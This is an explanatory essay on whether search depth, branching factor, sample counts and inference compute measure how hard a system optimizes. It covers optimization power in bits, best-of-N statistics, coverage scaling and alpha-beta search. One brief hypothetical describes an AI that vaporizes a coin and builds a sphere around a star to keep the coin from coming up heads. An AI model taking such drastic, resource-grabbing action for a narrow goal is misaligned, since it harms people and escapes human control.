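# Search depth, branching, samples and inference compute as measures of how hard a system optimizes

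## What would it mean to measure how hard a system optimizes?

Many computer programs solve problems by search: they produce several possible answers or courses of action, compare them and keep one. A chess program tries out possible continuations before it moves. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fifty solutions to a programming problem and submit one that passes the tests. Whoever runs the program has to set a budget for the search, counted in moves ahead, attempts or arithmetic operations. These budgets are easy to read off, which makes them a natural candidate for measuring how hard the system optimizes, meaning how strongly it pushes the result toward whatever its goal favors.

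Interest in measuring how hard a system optimizes comes partly from the worry that a slight flaw in its goals may do little harm under weak optimization but a great deal under strong optimization. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models "optimizing power" as an adjustable setting. At 0, four possible states keep their initial probabilities. At 1, the two most valued states gain probability, and at 10, only the most valued state does. Real systems have no such setting, but they do have a search budget, which is the obvious candidate for a measure.

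### The parts of a search

When a driver asks a navigation app for the way to the airport, the app generates candidate routes, estimates the travel time of each and shows the fastest. The *selector* is whatever picks one candidate from several. In this app it is the estimated travel time, but in other systems it may be a test suite, a proof checker, a majority vote among the candidates, or a reward model (a model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer). Without the comparison, the app would show the first route it generated. A system's *base policy* is the distribution of actions or answers it gives without search, and a good base policy may find the fastest route most of the time anyway.

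The *depth* of a search is how many steps ahead it looks. For the app, a step is a junction; in a two-player game, it is a *ply*, one player's move. The *branching factor* is the average number of options at each step. With three roads at every junction, a tree ten junctions deep holds 88,572 positions beyond the start. Suppose the app ignores roads that lead away from the airport and examines only 2,046 of these positions. The *effective branching factor* of a search is the branching factor of a full tree that has the same depth and as many positions as the search examined. A full tree ten junctions deep with two options at each step also has 2,046 positions beyond the start, so the app's effective branching factor is 2.

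*Search effort* is the work a system does to look for an outcome. People count it in samples (complete candidate answers), positions examined, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication). Search effort can go into one long attempt, called a *serial* search, or several shorter independent ones, called a *parallel* search. *Training compute* is the arithmetic used to make a model, and *test-time compute* is the arithmetic used to run it on a task. Training can partly replace search, and the *exchange rate* is the factor by which test-time compute can fall when training compute rises tenfold and performance stays the same. If ten times the training compute lets a program play equally well with a fifth of the test-time compute, the exchange rate is 5.

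Performance also needs units. For games, the usual unit is *Elo*, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score against each other. A lead of 200 points predicts about 76 percent of the available points. For problems with right and wrong answers, one measure is *coverage*, or pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Coverage overstates the performance of a system that has no good selector. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes in its account of repeated sampling that benefiting from extra candidates requires identifying a correct one.

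### Optimization power in bits

None of this vocabulary fixes how much optimization has taken place. A proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, does, and it looks only at the result. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's preferences. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divide by the total. The resulting fraction, p, is the chance that a random pick would have done as well or better. Then

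optimization power = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. Each further bit halves the target. A system that gets the second-best of eight outcomes has p = 2/8 and so 2 bits, to borrow an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023); a system with 20 bits can hit a target of about one in a million. The logarithm is there because the improbabilities get out of hand. Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), points out that far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters would be needed to match a Shakespeare play.

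Counting works when there are finitely many equally likely outcomes. Otherwise the formula requires a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimizer did nothing. Optimization power in this general sense is how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would be without the optimizer.

The measurement depends heavily on what the driver would do without the app. If the driver would otherwise turn at random at every junction, arriving at the airport on time is very unlikely, and the app is credited with a great many bits. If the driver would otherwise follow the road signs, it is credited with perhaps one or two. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* held that working out the default distribution "is the entire problem, basically". The discussion of *Optimisation Measures* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a visitor whose friend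 is driving to the airport. The visitor cannot guess the turns but fully expects to arrive on time, so a baseline of random turns does not match the visitor's beliefs. To construct that baseline, one has to forget that the friend is competent while keeping everything else one knows, and nobody has a general method for doing that.

The score also depends on the preference ordering, so the same route gets a different number of bits if routes are ranked by scenery instead of speed. An ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better.

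Bits add up across independent tasks, so a system can score higher by doing more tasks without becoming any stronger. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states. It scores 3 bits on one puzzle and 6 bits on two. A comparison between systems therefore has to use the same tasks, and average over runs if the results vary.

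### Power and effort

The formula has no term for work. One commenter complained that the metric ignores the number of trials and how many of them must happen one after another, and that it seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. Tim Tyler, commenting on *Optimization*, pointed out that if evaluations, time and resources do not count, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, because it tries every option and is certain to find the best one.

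In the 2012 discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, a defender of the measure replied to a critic that it does account for resource use indirectly, since a machine that spends all its time calculating never achieves anything and scores zero. The critic answered that exhaustive search would then get one score for ten minutes and another for ten years, so the metric is not well defined. Both points seem right, and the thread contains a way to reconcile them by attaching the score to a particular system, including its code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm. Optimization power can then vary with the resources available to the system, and it makes sense to ask how.

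Measuring how hard a system optimizes requires distinguishing *power*, what the system achieved, from *effort*, the resources it used. Yudkowsky thought effort should count as an input. When a senior AI researcher suggested rating an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, Yudkowsky was reminded of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should count lines of code as "lines spent", not "lines produced". On this account, intelligence is efficient optimization, or power divided by the resources used.

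Dividing bits of optimization by the resources used does not work very well, as Yudkowsky soon conceded to the economist Robin Hanson. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion floating-point operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but an 80-bit outcome is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, and the two minds may be far from equally well designed. When someone proposed dividing by time instead, in a 2012 rerun of the discussion, the reply was that bits per second makes the score proportional to clock speed, and that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold does not make it intelligent. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* retains only a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources.

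Two methods can have the same power but require very different amounts of effort. Suppose a sorted list has 1,024 entries and a program has to find one of them, with every position equally likely. Checking the entries in order takes about 512 lookups on average. Binary search compares the target with the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats until one candidate is left, which takes 10 lookups. Both methods single out one entry in 1,024, so both have a power of −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits, but checking in order takes about fifty times as many lookups.

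(That halving takes 10 lookups for 10 bits is no accident. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates, so no method that relies on such answers can guarantee success with fewer. But lookups and bits agree only for a searcher that wastes nothing and starts out knowing nothing about where the entry is.)

The gap between effort and optimization can be much wider. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from coming up heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a sphere around a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone. This enormous effort amounts to slightly less than 1 bit of optimization.

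### Why people count effort anyway

Ideally one would measure a system's optimization power, but nobody can compute it for most real tasks. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he proposed the measure, and offered it as an ideal to approximate. Computing it requires knowing the system's preferences, which an observer may have to infer from its behavior, and the full space of outcomes with a probability for each. That space is often unbounded. For example, a program that looks for the shortest program to do some job is searching among all possible programs, and nobody knows how much of that space it will have to cover until it succeeds.

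Measuring effort requires none of this. The commenters who noted the lack of trial counts in Yudkowsky's formula recommended using them, along with cost and running time, because one can calculate them without knowing anything about unexplored parts of the space. An engineer can also count tokens without a theory of what the model is optimizing for. Current research routinely reports such measures. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a study of code generation, reports the number of attempts and the total tokens for each method, and *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) adds up the dollar cost of all input and output tokens.

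These figures are acceptable measures of how much computation a system uses. To measure how hard it optimizes, they would have to meet further requirements. It helps to split these into four tests, since a budget may pass one and fail another.

### Four tests for a search budget

The weakest test of a measure is *order*, which requires that a larger budget mean more optimization within one system. The program that checks the list in sequence passes, since it finds the entry a quarter of the time if it has to stop after 256 lookups and half the time after 512. But when *Code-to-Harness* (2026) varied how much thinking Google's Gemini Flash model could do and whether it could run code, adding resources did not steadily improve results. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyzes a reason to expect systems with a noisy selector to fail this test: the candidate with the highest score tends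 to be one that the selector has overrated.

*Comparison between systems* requires that equal budgets mean equal optimization. With ten lookups, the halving method always succeeds, while the program that checks in order has a 10 in 1,024 chance, or about 1 percent. Someone who knew only that both programs had used ten lookups would therefore know almost nothing about what either had achieved.

For *comparison between tasks*, the number has to mean the same thing in each task. If the list is shuffled, ten lookups rule out only ten entries instead of all but one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the general point in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if that structure is absent or misleading.

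Legg meant this as an objection to measuring power by the size of the target, and another commenter illustrated it with two tasks. The first is to output 10 million bits such that no two neighbors are equal. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code will do it. The second is to output 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song in the MP3 format. Vastly more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, but it takes far more work. Yudkowsky answered that the alternating string really is harder for someone who guesses at random and learns only whether each guess passes. He said it looks easy because a human sees the short program without apparent effort. This is a fair defense of bits as a measure of rarity, but it means conceding that a rare result need not be difficult to produce. Bits therefore keep one meaning from task to task, though perhaps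 not the one people want, whereas a count of lookups depends on how the space is laid out and on what the searcher already knows about it.

The last test, *completeness*, requires that the measure count optimization done before run time and that wasted work not inflate it. Halving is quick only because the list was already sorted. Sorting 1,024 entries takes on the order of 9,000 comparisons, and a count of ten lookups omits them all. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the same ambiguity in Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers optimized once, when they built it, but the machine had to optimize afresh in every game. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* places systems on a spectrum between direct optimizers, which search for the best response at run time, and amortized ones, which evaluate a function learned in advance.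 A run-time budget captures the direct part but misses most of the amortized part.

Search budgets include wasted work. A program that looks up every entry twice doubles its number of lookups but finds nothing new. Scott Garrabrant's proposal in *Optimisation Measures* excludes wasted effort from a measure based on results by crediting an action only with the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would have produced an equally good result. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019), which deals with what goes wrong when a system optimizes an imperfect measure of what people want, warns that a long search time does not by itself indicate extreme effects.

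## What does the number of samples measure?

Sampling N answers and keeping the best one, usually called *best-of-N*, is about the simplest search there is. It uses no tree or lookahead, and each sample is independent of the others. If the selector never errs, a short calculation converts N into bits of optimization, which nobody can do for most kinds of search.

### From samples to bits

Suppose a language model writes N independent answers to a question, and a perfect selector ranks them without ties and returns the best. The obvious default distribution for Yudkowsky's formula is the model's base policy, since a user who did not search would get a single sample from it. The fraction p is then the share of base-policy answers at least as good as the selected one.

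For a single sample, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because the sample has a one in ten chance of being in the top tenth of the model's answers, the same chance of being in the next tenth, and so on. N samples are therefore like N random points on a line from 0 to 1, and the selector keeps the lowest. The points cut the line into N + 1 pieces with the same average length, so the lowest point is on average at 1/(N + 1). With 16 samples, on average 1/17 (about 6 percent) of the model's answers would be at least as good as the selected one.

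The average number of bits takes one more step, since the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, reduces best-of-N to a question about exponential random variables, which behave like the lifetimes of light bulbs that never age. For a single sample, −ln p is such a lifetime, with a mean of 1, and the best sample is the bulb that lasts longest. With N bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/N on average and the next 1/(N − 1) later. The last bulb burns alone for another 1. These waits add up to the harmonic number

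H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. For N = 16, H_N is 3.38, so the expected optimization power is about 4.9 bits.

Some of those bits come from luck. A single sample, with no selection, already averages 1/ln 2, or about 1.4 bits, because the formula assigns bits to any outcome that happens to rank high. A selector that picks at random from N samples in effect returns a single sample, so it adds no bits to that average, however large N is.

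Researchers who work on language models more often use a measure that starts from zero, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the base policy. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer is under best-of-N than under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers that best-of-N gives. An answer at position p wins if the other N − 1 samples all rank below it, which has probability (1 − p)^(N−1), and any of the N samples could be the winner. Best-of-N is therefore N(1 − p)^(N−1) times as likely to give that answer. The logarithm is ln N + (N − 1) ln(1 − p), and since ln(1 − p) averages −1/N for the winning sample,

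KL divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N

in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For N = 16 the result is 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits. The 4.9 bits describe how rare the selected answer is, and the 2.65 bits how far selection has shifted the whole distribution of answers.

| Samples (N) | Average share at least as good | Expected power (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Average best score, if scores are normal |
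|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1/17 | 4.9 | 2.65 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,001 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 3.85 |

(The last column is in standard deviations above the model's average answer.)

Doubling N from 16 to 32 adds 0.98 bits of expected power and 0.95 bits of KL divergence, and later doublings add even closer to one bit of each. So with a perfect selector, N ranks amounts of optimization correctly but is far from proportional to them. Each further bit takes about as many additional samples as all the earlier bits combined, so the logarithm of N tracks optimization far better than N does.

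The *win rate* of best-of-N is the chance that the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the base policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is at most N/(N + 1), or 94 percent for 16 samples. By this criterion, a cleverer use of the same samples would not help much. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-N is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that can only sample and evaluate, though it is not optimal for the average score.

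### Ties

Many papers had used the KL formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is the better answer. Best-of-N outputs 1 unless all N samples are 0, so its probability of outputting 1 approaches 1 as N grows, and the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or one bit. The formula gives 8.5 bits at N = 1,000 and keeps growing. The formula is only an upper bound, though a close one when the model is unlikely to repeat an answer in N samples. Mroueh shows that it is exact if the scores vary continuously and no two answers share a score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) accordingly uses the formula only as a bound.

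Ties matter a lot in practice because when a problem has right and wrong answers, all the right ones are equally good. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a correct answer is worth −log₂ p bits, and samples drawn after the first correct one add nothing. A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time can yield at most 2 bits, whether the model draws 16 samples or 10,000.

Using the base policy as the default distribution also leaves out everything that went into that policy. A novice who keeps the best of 16 drafts and a novelist who does the same both end up, on average, in the top 6 percent of their own drafts, so they get the same number of bits despite the novelist's years of practice. Equal N means equal optimization between systems only if such differences are ignored. N therefore fails the test of completeness, and it passes the test of comparison between systems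 only in a rather empty sense.

### What an extra bit buys

How much better a rarer answer is depends on how the base policy's scores are distributed, and for a normal distribution the gains are small. *The power of selection* (2022) starts from the fact that a normally distributed sample has about a 15 percent chance of landing more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a handful of samples will probably include one that good. But going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 raises the average best score by only 0.6 standard deviations, about a third of the gain from the first 16 samples.

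A derivation in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* shows where the slowdown comes from. Let M be the highest of N scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any positive t, the exponential e^(tM) is at most the sum of the same exponential over all N scores, which averages N·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms (and using the fact that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average) gives

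average of M ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The best score therefore grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of N. Doubling that bound requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 samples to 100 million.

Mroueh proves a more general version. If the base policy's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average improvement cannot exceed σ√(2·KL), where σ is the spread of the scores and the KL divergence is in nats. For N = 16 and σ = 1, the limit is 1.92 and the actual improvement is 1.77. The limit also holds for a model trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it unless the base policy's scores have fatter tails.

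The best score rises faster with more samples when the distribution of scores has a fatter tail. If the chance of a score above x falls as e^(−x), the average best score is H_N, and each doubling of N adds about the same amount. If that chance falls only as 1/x², a typical best score grows as the square root of N, so four times as many samples double it. One more bit can therefore add less to the best score than the last one did, the same amount or much more, and we can't tell which from N alone.

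### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of what repeated sampling does for language models. The researchers drew 10,000 independent answers per problem from two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (harder word problems), MiniF2F-MATH (problems to prove in the formal language Lean) and CodeContests (competitive programming).

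The fifth set was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported by users of open-source software. The team used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct for this set and stopped at 250 attempts because each attempt was a whole session of navigating and editing the code.

Brown and colleagues estimated pass@k from a larger collection of answers by computing the chance that k answers picked at random would include a correct one, then averaging over the problems. Coverage rose smoothly on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43 percent. This comparison somewhat favors repeated sampling, because an issue counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, which a programmer fixing a new bug does not have.

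Small models gained the most. Pythia-160M solved 0.27 percent of MATH problems with a single attempt, and 57 percent in at least one of 10,000 attempts. With the same increase in attempts, Gemma-2B went from 0.02 to 7.1 percent on CodeContests, while every Pythia model stayed at zero, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

The study also fitted a curve to the results, an *exponentiated power law*:

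coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here k is the number of samples, and a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. The value of a sets the coverage of a single sample, and b sets how quickly the remaining failures disappear as k grows. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the study, gives a = −1.33 and b = −0.43 for the smaller Llama model on MATH. These values imply coverage of 26 percent for one sample and 97.5 percent for 10,000, close to the 98.4 percent that the team measured.

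These curves show that N is a poor measure for comparing different systems. On CodeContests, the larger Llama model has a fitted coverage of about 8 percent with one sample, while Gemma-2B needed 10,000 samples to reach 7.1 percent. Within one family of models, Brown and colleagues found that the curves have nearly the same shape on a logarithmic axis and differ by a horizontal shift. A weaker model then needs a roughly constant multiple of the stronger one's samples to reach the same coverage, and one can convert between their budgets after measuring that multiple.

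### Why the average falls so slowly

If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.01, that chance is 90 percent after 10 attempts, 37 percent after 100 and 0.004 percent after 1,000. A power law is odd here because it falls far more slowly, by the same factor for each tenfold increase in attempts.

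Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of samples, using Brown's data for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. They found the same in data on *jailbreaking*, meaning attempts to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The power law appears only in the average across problems, and it comes from the mix of easy and hard ones.

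An invented set of 31 problems illustrates this. Each row has half as many problems as the row before, and they are ten times harder. The columns give the average number still unsolved after k attempts at each problem.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Problems | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
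| 0.001 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| All | 31 | 19.8 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The failures in each row fall quickly once k passes 1/p. But by then the next row is the main source of failures, and the total falls by only a little more than half for each tenfold increase in k. If each row had a third as many problems as the one before, instead of half as many, the total would fall by about two thirds each time. The steepness of the curve thus reflects how quickly the number of problems declines as they get harder.

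Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) for large k (with b now positive) if and only if the density of problems with success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The smaller b is, the more of the problems have success rates near zero. The theorems also explain why the last column of the table falls faster than the others. The invented set has no problem with a success rate below one in 100,000. Similarly, in jailbreaks of the smaller Llama 3 model, every harmful prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

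So the slope of a coverage curve describes the spread of difficulty in a set of problems for a particular model, not a general rate at which sampling turns into success. Brown's fits for the smaller Llama model give b = −0.43 on MATH, −0.11 on CodeContests and −0.08 on MiniF2F-MATH. The MiniF2F-MATH problems were adapted from MATH, and both fitted curves start at 26 percent, but with 10,000 samples the MATH curve reaches 97.5 percent and the MiniF2F-MATH curve about 53. (The MiniF2F-MATH fit is loose, off by three percentage points on average.) Asking for a formal proof instead of a final number evidently left many more problems with a tiny chance of success.

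N is therefore not comparable between tasks. If each sample has a probability p = 0.5 of solving a problem, a model with 1,000 samples will almost certainly solve it, but success represents only 1 bit of optimization and nearly all of the samples are unnecessary. If p = 0.001, the model succeeds 63 percent of the time, and success represents about 10 bits. On most CodeContests problems, all 1,000 samples may fail. In Brown's data, the larger Llama model never solved 87 of the 140 problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

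### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Since 10,000 samples per problem take a lot of compute, several groups have tried to predict coverage from far fewer. The usual method was to fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this treats the values at different k as independent, although they come from the same samples. They add that a small number of samples may show only the early part of the curve, before the power law sets in. They instead assume that success rates follow a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts of successes. They also use most of the samples on the hardest problems. Their forecasts were much more accurate. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also assumes a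 beta distribution and derives a power law from it. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) estimates the exponent by setting each problem aside once the model has solved it and tracking the model's progress on the rest.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show a limit on such forecasts. They prove that n samples per problem generally do not determine coverage beyond n, even with an unlimited number of problems. They construct two sets of problems that give identical results at 64 samples per problem. The failure rate then falls as 1/(k + 1) in one set and eventually falls exponentially in the other. On Brown's data, 16 samples per problem leave the failure rate at 1,000 samples uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and the task.

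Forecasts that assume a beta distribution can still be good, but then they rely on the assumption for information that the data don't contain. For the larger Llama model on GSM8K, all of the failure expected between 64 and 1,000 samples came from one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000. It solved every other problem more than 20 percent of the time. A smooth curve can't predict a single outlier like that, and in one of Singh and Singh's calculations the beta forecast was at least 85 times too low.

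Drawing more samples per problem helps reveal the tail, but testing more problems is the better way to estimate a model's average accuracy. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *When More Sampling Hurts* that 10,000 samples of one problem give about as much information about accuracy on the whole benchmark as two independent observations, because most of the variation is between problems.

A lack of successes is hard to interpret for the same reason. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported a test on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI sampled 100 more attempts at each of ten problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had failed to solve in 32 attempts, and none succeeded. This rules out there being many problems with p around 1 or 2 percent per attempt, but not smaller chances. Newer models have since solved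 far more of the benchmark.

Changing the model, and so p, can change the chance of success much more than any practical increase in N. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a modest example from 2026. On the hardest tier, ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38 percent of the problems, the same share that the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro solved in a single run.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on feedback about its own attempts, can change the shape of the curve. In an experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), it raised the share of training problems solved with one sample (pass@1) from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share solved within 256 samples (pass@256). *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 problems that a small mathematics model failed before such training and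 solved afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, so in these cases training raised the probability of correct answers that the model could already produce.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles on which a model solved none of them in 128 samples per puzzle, then solved all of them after training in stages. The 128 failures don't show whether its success rate before training was tiny or zero.

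### Coverage and the answer that comes out

The discussion so far assumes a way to recognize a correct answer. A proof checker can do this, and a test suite mostly can. For word problems, Brown and colleagues tried three substitutes on the same 10,000 samples: a majority vote, the answer with the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. With the smaller Llama model on MATH, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9 to 98.44 percent, but the best of the three selectors improved only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. This plateau starts at several hundred samples according to the paper's abstract and at about 100 according to its main text.

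The selectors missed solutions that were correctly reasoned. The team read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that had ended in the correct answer, and found that the reasoning was correct in more than 90 percent of them, including most of those for problems that the model rarely solved. Coverage would be misleading if the model had mostly reached the right numbers through bad reasoning, which could happen with thousands of attempts, because no selector could then be expected to find them.

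Bay and Yearick explain the reason in the case of majority voting. As N grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and scattered other answers otherwise. With 64 samples, the correct answer is almost certain to appear, but the wrong one will usually win, and it wins more reliably with more samples. A selector can therefore make results worse as N rises. Settling on an answer that has a 30 percent probability amounts to a KL divergence of 1.7 bits, and more votes will not increase it.

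The gap between coverage and voting accuracy can be large. Bay and Yearick examined 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88 percent, while voting leveled off at 45 percent by about 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems, but voting also succeeded on many others because the wrong answers were scattered, which let the correct one win with less than half of the votes. On the easier GSM8K problems, a larger model reached 100 percent coverage and 87 percent accuracy with voting.

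Reward models don't have this ceiling, but they have their own errors. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) studies systems that draw N samples and may submit several of them. It proves that neither majority voting nor selection by an imperfect reward model is guaranteed to keep its best performance as N grows, and it proposes a combination of the two that is guaranteed to do so.

Software falls between proofs and word problems, because a programmer can write tests but the tests may be wrong. In Brown's thesis, a system for SWE-bench problems wrote its own tests, ran the candidate solutions against each other on them, and had a model choose among the leaders. With ten candidates, it recovered a little over half of the difference between a single attempt and full coverage. Even the official tests are imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could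 pass the same code on one run and fail it on another. Of 122 CodeContests problems with known correct Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions, so for those problems extra samples partly served to find a correct program that the tests would accept.

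## What do depth and branching factor measure in a tree search?

Depth and branching factor describe how much evidence a tree search gathers before it chooses. A chess program may examine millions of positions as evidence about which move to play, but it chooses from only about 35 legal moves. In best-of-N, by contrast, every sample is a complete answer that the system could return.

### Minimax

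Suppose White has three legal moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program searches no further. The game isn't over at that point, so the program uses an *evaluation function*, a formula or neural network that estimates how good a position is for White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 7 | 4 |
| B | 2, 8, 6 | 2 |
| C | 9, 3, 1 | 1 |

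Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each move is worth the minimum of its row. The last row contains the highest score, 9, but Black would never choose the reply that leads to it. White picks the move with the highest value, which is A. This procedure is called *minimax*. In a deeper tree, the program works from the bottom up, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

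A tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d plies has b^d positions at its lowest level, called *leaves*. For chess, with b = 35, two plies give 1,225 leaves and four plies give 35^4 = 1,500,625. In *Research Re: Search & Re-Search*, a thesis on game-playing programs, Plaat (1996) considers a computer that evaluates a million positions per second and has three minutes per move. It can evaluate 180 million positions in that time, enough for five plies but not six.

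Almost no strong program searches this way. If all programs did, depth and branching factor together would determine the number of positions searched, and any of these figures could be used to measure effort.

### The same move from fewer positions

A program can often reject a move before it has evaluated all the replies. In the table, move A guarantees White a score of 4. The first reply to B leads to a 2, so B is worth at most 2 and the program can skip the other replies. The first reply to C doesn't rule it out, but the second leads to a 3, so the program can skip the third. It still chooses A, after evaluating six leaves instead of nine. This method is called *alpha-beta pruning*, after two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score to which Black can already limit White.

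The savings depend on the order in which the program examines moves. A program that examined C first, then B, then A would have to evaluate all nine leaves. One that began with A and always tried Black's strongest reply first would need only five.

Plaat explains the best case by asking what a proof of the minimax value has to contain. To prove that White can get at least a certain score in a four-ply search, it is enough to fix one move for White at each White turn and check every reply by Black. That takes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 leaves. To prove that White can't get more, it is enough to fix one reply at each Black turn and check every move by White, which takes another 1,225. The two sets share one leaf, at the end of the line in which both sides play their best moves. The total is

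35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449 leaves

The computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that no algorithm can establish the minimax value of such a tree with fewer. (Real games leave a little more room, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Plaat found that the smallest sufficient search was smaller than alpha-beta's best case by a factor of at least 1.25 in chess and 2 in checkers.)

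A four-ply search may evaluate 2,449 leaves or 1,500,625, depending on whether and how well it prunes, but the move it returns has the same minimax value either way. The larger search evaluates 613 times as many leaves without optimizing any harder, so depth is the better measure of optimization in this comparison. Depth is a poor measure of computation, though. With Plaat's 180 million positions, plain minimax reaches five plies, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering reaches ten, which takes about 105 million leaves.

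Nobody can order the moves perfectly without already knowing which are best. Programs get closer to a perfect ordering through *iterative deepening*. They search to a depth of one ply, then start again with two, then three, each time trying first the move that came out best in the previous round. Because the tree grows so fast with depth, the early rounds take little computation compared with the last one.

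### Effective branching factor

For a four-ply search, the effective branching factor is the number b for which

b + b² + b³ + b⁴ = positions examined beyond the start

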